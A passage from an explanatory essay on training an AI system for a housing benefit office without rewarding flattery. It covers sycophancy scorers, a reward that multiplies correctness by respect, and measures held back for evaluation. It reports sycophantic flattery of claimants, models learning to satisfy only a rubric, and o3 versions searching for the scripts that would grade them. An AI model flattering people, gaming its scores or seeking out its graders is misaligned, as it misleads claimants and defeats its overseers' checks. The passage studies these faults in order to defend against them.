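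A developer who penalises warmth to reduce flattery risks making the model curt. ELEPHANT's automated scorers flag replies that validate feelings, are indirect or accept the writer's framing. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this approach because it counts appropriate sympathy as sycophancy. Its researchers had a model write cold replies designed to keep all three scores low. The replies passed ELEPHANT and the researchers' own sycophancy test, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the person's feelings appropriately.

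A model trained only to lower its ELEPHANT scores could learn to ignore distress. Separate scores would at least reveal this. The housing office could test its own judge on four replies to a claimant whose objection is mistaken. Two would agree with her, one courteously and one curtly, and two would correct her in the same two ways. A sound respect score should be high for both courteous replies and low for both curt ones. If the courteous correction scored well below the courteous agreement, the judge would be counting agreement as respect.

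The two qualities cannot be fully separated. Telling a claimant that her account is untrue without saying why is disrespectful partly because of how it disagrees with her. A developer who trains on both scores also has to combine them, which again requires choosing weights.

### Rewarding respect only when the substance is right

Another remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them:

reward = correctness × respect

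Correctness is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the earlier example, with the claimants' ratings as the respect score, the honest model would average 3.4 and the flattering model 1.0, because eight of the flattering model's ten replies were wrong and would score zero however courteous they were.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that combine the two kinds of reward differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, describes a study that used correctness checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the answer would have missed. These results suggest that rubrics and correctness checks can work together, but neither study made the reward for respect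 depend on a correct answer.

The rule needs cases with known answers, as the counterfactual tests of voice do, so it suits housing benefit better than discretionary payments. Correctness also has to include an accurate answer to what the claimant said, because otherwise a system that politely refused an invalid claim without reading her statement would earn full marks for that reply. Even among correct replies, the ones that flattered her most could earn the highest ratings.

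### Keeping some measures out of training

The office can also reserve some measures for evaluation. It might train System B on a rubric for its letters, but use claimant surveys, expert reviews and the counterfactual tests of voice only to check the results. Training would then not directly push the model to satisfy those measures. If the rubric score rose while the reserved measures stayed flat or fell, the model would probably be learning to satisfy only the rubric.

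The reserved measures have to cover the likely faults. The warm models passed standard tests of ability, and the updated GPT-4o passed OpenAI's usual checks, because those tests measured other things. An office that wants to detect flattery should include test cases in which upset claimants are wrong about a rule, and count how often the system corrects them.

A reserved measure loses some of its independence when a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the developer trains 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the best score. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen version's score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The office should therefore test that version again on new cases before relying on its score.

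Reserving a measure also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues found versions of o3 that searched for the scripts that would grade them, even though they were told to complete a task. Submitting test claims through the ordinary form, mixed in with real ones, would give System B fewer signs that it was being scored.
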